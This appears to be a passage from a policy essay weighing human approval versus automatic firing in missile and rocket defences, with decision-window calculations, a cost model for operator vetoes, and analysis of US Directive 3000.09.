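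Friction also limits how many weapons an armed force can run. A trained operator has to be awake at the console to give consent, and covering one post for a full day takes at least three people on eight-hour shifts. An army with few trained operators has to choose where it puts its batteries, and may leave them out of places where they would do little good. This part of the argument also applies to an override, because somebody has to be there to press the stop control.

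Training might have a longer-term benefit. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, warns of "moral deskilling". Soldiers acquire military virtues through repetition on the job, so they may lose them when machines take over the decisions. An operator stays in practice at doubting the computer only by sometimes having to refuse a shot, and Güneysu expects human control over autonomous weapons to be too little and too late. The benefit would come from drills in which refusal is the right answer, which a crew could run whether or not its weapon has an approval step.

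Finally, a slow and imperfect check sometimes catches an error. Crootof and colleagues describe a computer system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when it acted alone. When a human reviewed the case, the figure was 44 per cent. The reviewers were not under the time pressure of a missile attack, and the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, but the example shows that a poor check can be worth having when the machine is very unreliable. It is weaker evidence for keeping a veto over a weapon that seldom makes mistakes, because the operator would have to spot one bad track among hundreds of good ones.

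The main objection is that friction can lead to the loss of the ship or the base. A delayed trade loses money for someone who chose to trade, but in missile defence the enemy chooses when to attack, and the approval step slows only the defender. If six missiles approach a destroyer together and the operator takes ten seconds over each, the sixth approval comes a minute after the operator began. The limit on the rate of fire therefore does the most harm when many missiles arrive at once, which is when the ship most needs its defences.

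The same difference weakens an appeal to nuclear history. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a belief among arms control experts that human control can lower risk significantly even if it makes a system less efficient, and claims that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. But inefficiency in a nuclear force means launching late or not at all, which is usually what everyone wants, while in a missile defence it means the incoming missile gets through.

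Supporters of friction can respond by introducing it before an engagement instead of during one. An armed force could require two people to switch on the automatic mode, make the setting lapse after some hours, and forbid a battery to operate without a trained crew. These measures slow the weapon's use and adoption without taking time from the decision window. They are also compatible with acknowledged autonomy, so for anyone who finds them sufficient, friction is no longer a reason to require human approval of each shot.

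### Deterrence and escalation

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes strategic stability as a condition in which rival states see no need to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. A human step might protect that condition by stopping a machine's error from turning into an attack. Advocates cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a watch officer had minutes to judge a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction.

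Human approval might also signal a state's intentions to its rivals. If a person approves every shot, a rival can treat a shot as the other state's decision and the absence of a shot as restraint. If weapons fire by themselves, the rival has to guess whether a shot was ordered or resulted from a fault. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country might even want its adversaries to keep humans in control, because it would fear their machines more than their officers. But the signal can also make a crisis worse, because a government that has always insisted that a human approves each shot will find it harder to persuade anyone that a particular shot was an accident.

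However, automatic defences may deter attacks better. An adversary has less reason to fire a large salvo at a ship if it expects the guns to respond within a second than if it expects the crew to hesitate. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which an attacker holds back because the attack would probably fail, rather than for fear of retaliation, which is deterrence by punishment. Denial works here only if the adversary knows that the defence is automatic and believes that it is effective, which is a reason to state openly that the automatic mode exists. A state could do that without publishing the criteria that trigger a shot.

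Much of this disagreement comes from treating interception and retaliation as one decision. Interception targets an incoming weapon, often close to whatever that weapon threatens, and normally kills nobody. Retaliation hits the other side's forces or territory, is likely to kill people, and invites a further response. Unlike interception, it can usually wait. The Soviet Perimeter system is an example of how retaliation could be automated. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to transmit the order to strike. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

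Most worry about accidental war concerns decisions of that kind. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. A state can keep that commitment and still let a ship's gun fire automatically at a missile. Automatic interception may even help leaders keep control of retaliation, because they will be under less pressure to hit back quickly if the ship is still afloat.

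The separation no longer holds when an interceptor destroys a crewed aircraft. Another government then has to respond to the defensive shot itself, and a human step before it could prevent a war. This is the most persuasive use of the escalation argument in missile defence, but it depends on the person being better than the machine at telling an aircraft from a missile. The captain of the Vincennes himself made the decision to fire. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that automation bias in human-machine teams can itself lead to accidents and unintended escalation.

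In Horowitz's account of how trust changes over time, people often believe a new technology works better than it does, and they stop looking for errors. Later, they can come to distrust a system that has become reliable. If he is right, a human check is weakest while the machine is new and makes the most mistakes, and operators become more willing to overrule the machine when they have less reason to.

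Unlike a Phalanx gun protecting one ship, a defence able to stop many long-range nuclear missiles could also cause instability without any error. Horowitz argues that states take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident of their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Such a defence might reduce a rival's confidence and, by this reasoning, tempt the rival to automate its own forces. An approval step would do little to help, because the rival fears that the defence will work.

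States could also explain accidents to each other directly. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, in which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. If it also covered older automatic defences, a government could use it to explain a mistaken shot. This would provide some of the signalling value of a human step without delaying the defence, but a rival would still have to believe the explanation.

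### Legitimacy

People may object to how a state uses force even when the force is lawful and effective. One reason to involve a person is that people can explain themselves. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in it, though the method of data collection mattered far more than who or what decided. They add that a person who does not understand the basis of a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation. An operator who saw only the computer's label would have this problem at an inquiry.

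The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini say that human control must always fulfil three roles in the legitimate use of weapons.

- As a **fail-safe actor**, the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. Even if machines make fewer mistakes than people overall, they make different ones, including some that a person would easily avoid.
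- As an **accountability attractor**, the person ensures that somebody can bear criminal responsibility if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. Convictions for such crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a commander might plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do.
- As a **moral agency enactor**, the person ensures that a moral agent, which a machine is not, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

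A nominal veto fulfils none of these roles well. An operator who cannot check a track in time is a poor fail-safe. The veto leaves someone to prosecute, but that person probably lacks the intent or knowledge that a conviction requires, so the accountability attractor becomes a moral crumple zone. If the operator approves whatever appears, it is hard to say that the decision reflects the operator's moral agency more than that of the commander who set the rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervising decisions made at superhuman speed may leave only an illusion of control. Their argument therefore supports a real veto but does little to justify keeping a weak one.

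A supporter of the veto could reply that removing it because it is weak against salvos would also remove it against a single slow aircraft, where it may be effective. That is a good reason to keep the veto for slow aircraft, but not for salvos.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) base their objection to autonomous weapons on the history of systematic killing. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people hand responsibility to an authority, routinisation removes the occasions for moral doubt, and dehumanisation strips victims of their human status. They find all three in autonomous weapons, where the machine acts as the authority, the operator performs a small technical task, and the target becomes a pattern in the data. They conclude that such weapons degrade their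 users as well as the people they kill.

They limit the claim to what they call "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising for elimination become paramount, and do not object to all orderly methods of fighting. The limit matters because a rocket has no moral status to degrade, so shooting one down treats nobody as an object. People below the interception have a claim to protection from fragments, but choosing firing sectors carefully protects them better than pressing a button seconds before the shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini also accept this difference, and regard Phalanx and Iron Dome as largely unproblematic when crews use them as intended, against shells and missiles.

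Routinisation may still matter even when the usual targets are rockets, which have no dignity to violate. A crew that has approved hundreds of harmless engagements against rockets has learned that approval is always correct. If a helicopter then appears with the same symbol, the crew may approve that engagement too, partly out of habit, and kill the people on board.

When the target may be a crewed aircraft, the moral objection depends partly on whether the computer has identified it correctly. If a weapon correctly classifies an enemy bomber and fires under its rule, it kills people whom no one has specifically decided to kill, and the dignity argument applies in full. If it mistakes an airliner for a missile, the immediate failure is misidentification, and the system lacks a human fail-safe. Renic and Schwarz would probably see an affront to dignity here too, since they locate the wrong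 in a process that cannot recognise a person's moral worth. But an operator who sees only a symbol cannot recognise that worth either. The dignity argument therefore supports an approval step for tracks that could have people aboard, provided that the operator has some way to find out whether they do.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects the comparison on which these arguments depend. He says critics imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, but decades of psychological research show that people in combat do none of this reliably. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic call this confidence an article of faith. They point out that some of Heller's evidence comes from companies, including a claim of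 nearly 95 per cent certainty in detecting weapons, which appeared in a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels.

That exchange is about weapons that would have to recognise combatants, and it does not apply neatly to missile defence. Nobody doubts that a computer can time an interception better than a person can. Heller's general point about human weakness applies to a tired operator with ten seconds to decide, but the operator's unreliability does not show that the radar's classification is correct.

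### Whether defence sets a precedent for offence

Some opponents of acknowledged autonomy may accept that a gun should fire at rockets by itself but still not want a government to say so. They fear that states that openly accept machines that select and engage targets in defence will find it harder to object to such machines in attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes one way autonomy could spread. Military leaders see that the machines are faster and perhaps cheaper, replace more operators with them, and end up with operations too complex for people to oversee.

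There is evidence that a practice can spread in this way. Renic and Schwarz write that the United States first justified drone killings as strikes on confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", and that its standards fell as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had started to become too easy. However, the standards fell even though people piloted the drones and approved the strikes.

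The debate over autonomous weapons provides a more direct example. Heller argues that such weapons are not a radical departure, citing older ones such as the Mark 46 torpedo and CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Schwarz and Renic reply that these are not comparable with weapons that use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. A supporter of the precedent argument could say that this is how precedents work, with an accepted weapon helping to justify a different one.

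Openly acknowledging autonomy would change what governments admit more than what they do, because the precedent already exists. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. The admission could still matter in law, because customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law permits or requires it, and a public statement is good evidence of that belief.

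States have also sometimes treated defensive and offensive weapons differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of Brimstone, a British air-launched missile that could originally only search for its own targets within an area. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person choose the target with a laser. British ships had carried Phalanx, which has an automatic mode, for years by then, but the RAF still did not accept the same autonomy in a missile fired at the ground.

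Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, also distinguishes between settings. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his US Army Rangers to fire because radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He argues that machines may inform such decisions but should not make them, because ground combat requires people to infer intent from confusing scenes. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments", such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace.

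His story is weak evidence that people judge well, because he made the wrong decision despite having experienced soldiers, several sources of information and full authority. It better supports having someone who answers for a mistake. His concession also does not cover all missile defence. A destroyer in mid-ocean fits the description, one near a busy coast fits it less well, and a gun at an airbase with helicopters on approach hardly fits at all. A government that wanted to limit the precedent could draw a similar distinction and acknowledge autonomy only against uncrewed projectiles and only in stated kinds of place. That might limit the precedent better than claiming that a human approves every shot, because other states can tell that the claim is false and copy the practice.

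### Positions between the two

The simplest compromise is to drop the approval step, which causes delay, but keep an override. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow this only for weapons whose sole function is to defend against objects such as missiles and shells.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey rejects both approval of a target that a program has selected and a time-restricted veto. Under pressure, he argues, people rely on fast, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt, accepts suggestions and ignores missing evidence. He adds that a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. His example of a hurried veto is the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, though in some of them a person had approved the shot. His psychological point is still plausible. But the control he considers ideal includes time to deliberate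 on each target, and a ship defending itself with Phalanx would often not have that time, so his standard would prohibit the weapon in the situation it exists for.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more flexible approach, in which the level of human control varies with the threat. Under their strict default, a person deliberates about each target or at least chooses from a list. States could then agree on exceptions through if-then "bridge rules". The conditions would cover the weapon's purpose and targets, where it operates, and how it works. Learned decision-making or long searches for targets would count in favour of more human control. In one of their examples, a human override is enough if the weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. They generally reject weapons with no human involvement after activation, unless the limits of time and space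 are so tight that each targeting decision can be traced to a person.

At a missile battery, such a rule could require approval for slow tracks and an override for fast ones. The rule should rely on properties that the radar measures directly, such as speed and trajectory, rather than on the computer's identification, because a helicopter mislabelled as a missile would automatically lose the protection meant for helicopters. It should treat a track as possibly crewed until those measurements rule that out. This still leaves a gap for fast jets, which can look more like missiles. The crew also has to know at every moment which control applies to which track.

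The remaining proposals set minimum conditions for a veto. Sharkey lists five: awareness of the situation in the target area, the ability to notice changes, active mental participation, time to deliberate, and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Crootof and colleagues say a person might legitimately bear responsibility for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it.

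*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns a list of this kind into a number. It scores a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it can understand it, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\text{human control} = \sum_d w_d \, s_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

Here $s_d$ and $w_d$ are the score and weight for each of the five dimensions. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30. The paper states that no published survey was found from which to derive the weights.

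A weighted average is a poor test of a veto, whatever the weights, because a veto needs all of its conditions at once. A weapon could score 1 on everything except time, where it scores 0 because its action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can observe it. Nobody could ever stop this weapon, but it would still average at least 0.70, since the weight on time cannot exceed 0.30. The lowest score, which is 0 here, is a better guide.

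The conditions also need testing on real crews. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, says that meaningful human control is a legal and engineering requirement, but that the interface for it has not yet been validated. It sets a target of 2029–2030 for testing override and abort mechanisms with operators under realistic conditions, and adds that operators cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect.

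Testers could insert false tracks, including simulated aircraft with the wrong label, into a missile battery's ordinary drills. For each kind of threat, they would count how often the crew stopped the engagement in time. If crews almost never stop a bad shot at a fast, low track, the veto over such tracks is nominal and should be described that way in the battery's orders. If they often stop bad shots at slow tracks, the veto there is real and worth keeping. The testers would also have to count the genuine missiles that crews refused to engage, since a crew could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

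## Calculations: how many seconds a person has and when a veto helps

Whether a crew can stop a bad shot depends first on how much time it has. The decision window $W$ can be worked out from five quantities:

$$W = \frac{R_d - R_i}{v_t} - \frac{R_i}{v_m} - t$$

$R_d$ is the distance at which the radar detects the threat, and $R_i$ is the distance at which the defender wants to hit it. The threat flies at speed $v_t$ and the interceptor at an average speed $v_m$. The tracking time $t$ is how long the system needs to turn the first radar reflections into a track it can shoot at.

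The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from the point of detection to the point of interception. The interceptor has to arrive there at the same moment, so the second term subtracts its flight time, and the third subtracts the tracking time. The person has the remaining time to decide. A negative result means the interceptor would have to leave before the system had a usable track. The formula assumes that the threat flies straight at the defender and that speeds stay constant.

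### A destroyer and a sea-skimming missile

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives a formula for the radar horizon. With the constant rounded, it is

$$R_d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{H_a} + \sqrt{H_m}\right)$$

where $H_a$ and $H_m$ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres, and the answer is in kilometres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

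Suppose, for illustration, that the destroyer is to hit the missile 10 km away, its interceptor averages 800 m/s, and tracking takes 10 seconds. The table compares a missile slightly slower than sound with one that flies at more than twice the speed of sound.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 10 km | 58.7 s | 19.6 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 10 km | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
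| Tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Decision window** | **about 36 s** | **about −3 s** |

The crew would have no time to approve an interception of the faster missile at 10 km. They would have a window of 17 seconds if they let it come to 1.5 km, which Smith lists as the minimum range of the Evolved Sea Sparrow, a short-range interceptor on US destroyers. But at that distance the missile would be less than two seconds from the ship, with no time for another interceptor if the first one missed.

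So the window depends on how close the defender is willing to let the threat get. At these speeds, each second of thought brings the interception about 220 metres closer for the slow missile and 420 metres closer for the fast one. If the ship fires at the slow missile as soon as it has a track, the first interception happens at about 18 km. Smith assumes that a ship fires, checks the result and needs ten seconds before it can fire again. On that assumption, the destroyer gets four shots before the missile is within 1.5 km. A captain who thinks for the whole 36 seconds still gets three, though the third is only just in time.

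The captain has time for only one shot at the fast missile, however quickly he or she decides. An interceptor launched immediately meets the missile 8.8 km from the ship. One launched ten seconds later meets it at 4.5 km, five seconds before it would reach the ship.

Assuming a faster interceptor adds only a few seconds to the window. At about 1,360 m/s, the speed Smith gives for the Evolved Sea Sparrow, the window against the fast missile at 10 km would be 2 seconds instead of −3. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (National Academies, 2001) describes a slower ship-defence missile that takes 25 seconds to reach 6.5 km. To hit the fast missile even at that distance, the ship would have to launch this interceptor about 12 seconds before the track was ready.

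The ten seconds for tracking are less certain. *Missile Defense Problem*, a textbook chapter by Boord and Hoffman, also uses ten seconds for a defence system's reaction time, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses eight for a hypothetical system. But a reaction time may already include the crew's decision, as it does in Smith's description of the delay. If so, the formula counts part of the person's time twice, and the real windows are a few seconds longer.

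Detecting the missile earlier helps much more. Boord and Hoffman work through examples in which the radar picks up a missile at 56 km, about twice the horizon distance used here. If an aircraft or another ship gave the destroyer a track at that range, the window for the fast missile would grow from −3 to about 29 seconds. The attacker can delay detection, and so shorten the window, by making the missile fly lower. Many of the missiles in Smith's tables approach at 3 metres, which would shorten this destroyer's window by about 7 seconds against the slow missile and 2 against the fast one.

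A raid also shortens the window. Boord and Hoffman explain that ships can usually launch interceptors only one at a time. If six slow missiles arrive together and the launcher needs five seconds between shots, the last interceptor leaves 25 seconds after the first. The captain then has 11 seconds instead of 36 before the first launch. One order could cover all six, but the captain would then approve the tracks as a group without examining each one, much as happens under an engagement rule.

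The problem is larger for Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is developing. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who work in the industry, support the programme in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. They expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches, with seconds to assign interceptors and "no time for a human decision on each shot".

### Rockets and mortar rounds

Rockets fired from far away can leave more time than a sea-skimming missile, because radar can detect them soon after launch. In The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*, Lieutenant Colonel Levi Itach, who headed the Israeli army's early-warning branch, describes a Grad rocket with a range of 40 km that flies for two minutes. His soldiers learn of the launch after five seconds, and five seconds later more radars narrow down where the rocket will land.

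Itach was explaining sirens, not interception, so the remaining inputs are illustrative. If a battery has a usable track after 10 seconds, the planned interception is 15 seconds before impact, and the interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the rocket, the operator has 80 seconds.

The early-warning branch waits for much of the flight before sounding the siren. Civilians get 45 seconds to reach shelter, which implies that the siren sounds about 75 seconds after launch. By then the predicted impact area is smaller, so fewer people have to run. A battery with a long window could also wait to find out whether the rocket will land where it can hurt anyone.

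An operator closer to the launcher has little time. According to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*, people in Israel may have only 15 to 90 seconds to reach safety, depending on how far they live from Gaza. Suppose a battery gets a usable track 15 seconds before impact and must intercept 5 seconds before impact. If its interceptor flies for 5 seconds, the operator has 5 seconds to decide.

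Ignoring air resistance, a mortar round fired at 45 degrees to a distance $R$ stays in the air for roughly $\sqrt{2R/g}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 29 seconds for a mortar 4 km away and 20 seconds for one 2 km away. A steeper shot to the same distance would take longer.

*C-RAM Systems Become Priority* (2011), an article on a defence blog, says that the gun's shells take 3 seconds to fly 1,800 metres and destroy themselves after 3.8 seconds. A round fired from 4 km away comes within 1,800 metres of its target about 11 seconds before impact, so the gun has to fire 14 seconds before impact to hit it at that distance. If detection and tracking take ten seconds, as in the Grad example, the operator has about 5 seconds to decide. Waiting to hit the round at 1 km raises this to about 11 seconds, but leaves the gun less time to keep firing if the first burst misses.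 With the mortar 2 km away, the operator has no time to decide even if the gun waits to hit the round at 1 km.

### What a person can do in that time

An operator with the half-second reaction time Cummings gives could press a button within every positive window above, even the 5 seconds for a mortar round, but judging whether to press it takes longer.

The US Navy's fighting in the Red Sea gives a better idea of how long captains get. In a CBS television report, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile. The captain of the USS Mason said he could see such missiles one to two minutes out. On these figures, the decision takes up roughly 8 to 25 per cent of the time from detection to impact.

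The captains had those 9 to 15 seconds to decide, but they may have needed more or less time. Four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles, so trained captains can evidently make a yes-or-no decision that quickly when they expect an attack. The decision was also fairly easy in one respect, because the captains could rule out an airliner if the object was falling at five times the speed of sound.

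By this measure, the 36 seconds for the slow sea-skimming missile and the 80 seconds for the Grad are enough for a decision, and possibly for one radio call if somebody answers promptly. The 5 seconds for the mortar round are enough to press a button but not to check anything. A person with 11 seconds could make a decision like those made in the Red Sea only if the display already showed what they needed to know.

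Close-in guns leave even less time. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes the weapons as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Smith gives Phalanx a range of 1.5 km, which the slow missile covers in 5 seconds and the fast one in less than 2. A person could press a button within 5 seconds, so the Navy's phrase is too strong if "reaction" means only that, but it is fair if it means checking a track. Any useful human decision has to come before the missile is within the gun's range.

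An override has a different time limit from an approval, which must come before launch. The interceptor's flight time therefore reduces the time available for approval. If the crew can abort the interceptor in flight, as Patriot operators can, that flight time, 12.5 seconds in the ship example, becomes extra time for an override. Against the fast missile at 10 km, a supervisor has no time to approve a launch but could still have most of the 12.5 seconds to abort the interceptor. Gun crews can stop a burst but cannot recall shells, so they do not get this extra time.

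*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) recommends that designers generally require the operator's consent, except when almost no time is available, because this keeps the operator engaged and reduces automation bias. That seems right, but the exception should probably begin earlier, once the operator has too little time to check the track, because consent then requires little engagement.

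### When a veto is worth having

Having enough time does not make a veto worthwhile, since a person can also stop shots that the weapon should have taken. A simple model compares the two effects. Suppose that the machine nominates targets, meaning that it proposes to fire at them, and let

- $p$ be the share of nominated targets that are false, such as a friendly helicopter that the computer has labelled a rocket;
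- $h$ be the chance that the person stops a shot at a false target;
- $f$ be the chance that the veto lets a real threat through, because the person refuses wrongly or approves too late;
- $C_F$ be the cost of shooting at a false target, and $C_M$ the cost of letting a real threat through.

For each nomination, the veto prevents an average loss of $p \cdot h \cdot C_F$ and causes an average loss of $(1-p) \cdot f \cdot C_M$. It therefore helps if

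$$p \cdot h \cdot C_F > (1-p) \cdot f \cdot C_M$$

and breaks even when the share of false targets is

$$p^* = \frac{f \cdot C_M}{f \cdot C_M + h \cdot C_F}$$

If $h$ is 20 per cent, $f$ is 1 per cent and the two kinds of error do equal harm, the break-even share is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8 per cent. In 1,000 nominations at that rate, 48 targets would be false, and the person would stop about ten of those shots. The other 952 would be real, and the veto would let about ten of them through. These values, like all those for the model below, are illustrative. Experiments and drills would have to supply real ones.

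With equal costs, the result depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $f$. An operator who refused shots at random would block the same share of shots at real and false targets, so the veto would help only if more than half of all nominated targets were false. The same threshold applies to an approval step with a negative decision window. Nobody can approve in time, so the weapon is in effect switched off and both $h$ and $f$ are 100 per cent.

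In the model, a very accurate weapon is also hard to improve with a veto. If one nominated target in 1,000 is false and the operator catches 20 per cent of the false ones, the veto helps only if it lets through fewer than about one real threat in 5,000. An operator who hesitated too long once in a few thousand engagements could cancel the benefit.

An override usually lowers both $f$ and $h$, since the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. The better control depends on which number falls more, and may differ between a gun and a missile that the crew can abort.

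### Air traffic, saturation and people aboard

The table shows how the break-even share changes when the situation does.

| Illustrative case | $h$ | $f$ | Cost of a false shot compared with a missed threat | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 1% | Equal | 4.8% |
| Slow tracks near an airbase, with time to call the tower | 50% | 1% | Equal | 2.0% |
| Saturation attack | 10% | 10% | Equal | 50% |
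| False targets are airliners | 20% | 1% | Ten times as high | 0.5% |
| Saturation attack with airliners nearby | 10% | 10% | Ten times as high | 9.1% |

Friendly air traffic strengthens the case for a veto in two ways. More aircraft give the radar more chances to mislabel one, which raises $p$. The crew may also have a flight schedule or a radio link to check against, which raises $h$ and lowers the break-even share.

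However, a machine can perform some of these checks too. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008), a US Army article, quotes the C-RAM programme's director as saying that some possible engagements "were automatically aborted" to avoid endangering friendly aircraft. Such a check removes some false targets before the operator sees them. The ones that remain are fewer and probably harder to recognise, so both $p$ and $h$ fall, and a human veto might no longer be worth having.

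Saturation makes the veto less useful in almost every respect. Most tracks are real, the operator has less time to examine each one, and late approvals become more common. In the table's example, half of the nominated targets would have to be false for the veto to break even. In the last row, where false targets are airliners, the figure drops to 9.1 per cent, but during a heavy attack the actual share could easily be lower.

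In peacetime, by contrast, nobody is attacking, so every target the machine nominates is false, $p$ is 100 per cent and even a poor veto is valuable. This supports varying human control with the level of danger. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that the general in charge of Golden Dome described such an arrangement, with humans fully in the loop in peacetime and more automation as the threat grows. They object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has grown. The model partly supports their objection, because $p$ is highest just before the first real attack, when a nervous commander may already have switched to automatic.

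$C_F$ is higher when a false target has people aboard. If the computer mistakes clutter for a missile, the defender wastes an interceptor, which can cost as much as $4 million according to Rev's transcript. If it mistakes an airliner for a missile, hundreds of people may die. Testers should count these two kinds of error separately, because a single value of $p$ combines them. A weapon that often fires at clutter but almost never at aircraft may have a high $p$ and still gain little from a veto.

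The harm from a missed threat, $C_M$, can be just as great, because a destroyer carries far more people than a helicopter. If $C_M$ were ten times $C_F$, the break-even share in the starting case would rise from 4.8 to 33 per cent. A second layer of defence, such as Phalanx, lowers $C_M$ because a threat that gets past the interceptors may still not hit. Setting the two values also requires a moral judgement, which no measurement can settle, about how to weigh the defender's own crew against strangers in the air.

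### What the model leaves out

In the model, $h$ is a fixed property of the operator, but the person and the machine often make the same errors, for instance because both rely on the same radar. Suppose an operator catches half of the false targets in drills where the display shows a clue. If only one error in five in real use comes with such a clue, and the operator never catches the others, the true $h$ is 10 per cent. The break-even share in the starting case then rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent. Drills that use only obvious errors will therefore overstate how much a veto helps.

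The numbers also change as people learn. Routine approvals may lower $h$, and practice at refusing may raise it. Engineers can use a record of refused shots to correct the software, so a veto that loses slightly more than it saves this year might still reduce $p$ later. An enemy might also learn to send decoys that look like aircraft to make the crew hesitate.

Deterrence and legitimacy do not appear in the inequality at all. Nor does the dignity objection in the case of a correctly identified enemy bomber, since the model counts only mistakes as false. One way to include such considerations is to add a value $V$ that the veto has in every engagement, whatever the person decides:

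$$p \cdot h \cdot C_F + V > (1-p) \cdot f \cdot C_M$$

If 1 per cent of nominated targets are false and the other values stay as in the starting case, the veto prevents two bad shots in 1,000 nominations and lets about ten real threats through. To justify keeping it, $V$ would have to equal about 0.8 per cent of the harm from a missed threat in each engagement, or the harm from nearly eight missed threats over the 1,000. Someone who values the veto for its friction or its legitimacy may accept that harm, but it would fall on the people on the ship or the base. Deterrence could make $V$ negative if an adversary is more willing to attack a defence that waits for a person.

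## Written rules and official statements

Someone has to decide how much harm from missed threats to accept in order to keep a human veto, and a government that has decided could tell the public. The United States has been partly open about this since 2012. Its written rules class a defence that fires by itself as an autonomous weapon, even if a crew is watching and can stop it. But in 2026, when the Pentagon was under orders to update those rules, its officials told reporters that a human is always in the loop.

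### The exemption for supervised defences

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Phalanx therefore counts as autonomous in automatic mode, as do Aegis and Patriot in the modes in which they fire unless somebody objects.

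A weapon is semi-autonomous only if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group has to be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a type of target, such as one model of aircraft. An engagement rule that covers every fast, low, inbound track describes a type, so a captain cannot avoid the "autonomous" label by arguing that he or she selected the targets when writing the rule.

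Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it before fielding. The exemption for base and ship defences that Horowitz described covers "operator-supervised" weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The table compares this clause and a related one after it with the Department of Defense's 2012 version.

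| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Bases | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
| Ships and vehicles | Onboard defence of manned platforms | Onboard or networked defence of platforms with people aboard |
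| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered when deployed on operations |

An official described the 2023 update to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, as "a clarification, not a major change". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that it changed little of substance, as did Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the whole directive inadequate.

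For missile defence, though, the last three rows of the table do widen the exemption. A launcher can now qualify while protecting a base many kilometres away, where its crew may not know the air traffic well. The Pentagon now also exempts defences of uncrewed vessels, which is harder to justify. The usual reason for letting a ship's gun fire by itself is that sailors will die if it fires late. If nobody is aboard, a missed threat destroys only equipment, so a veto that sometimes saves an aircraft is worth more.

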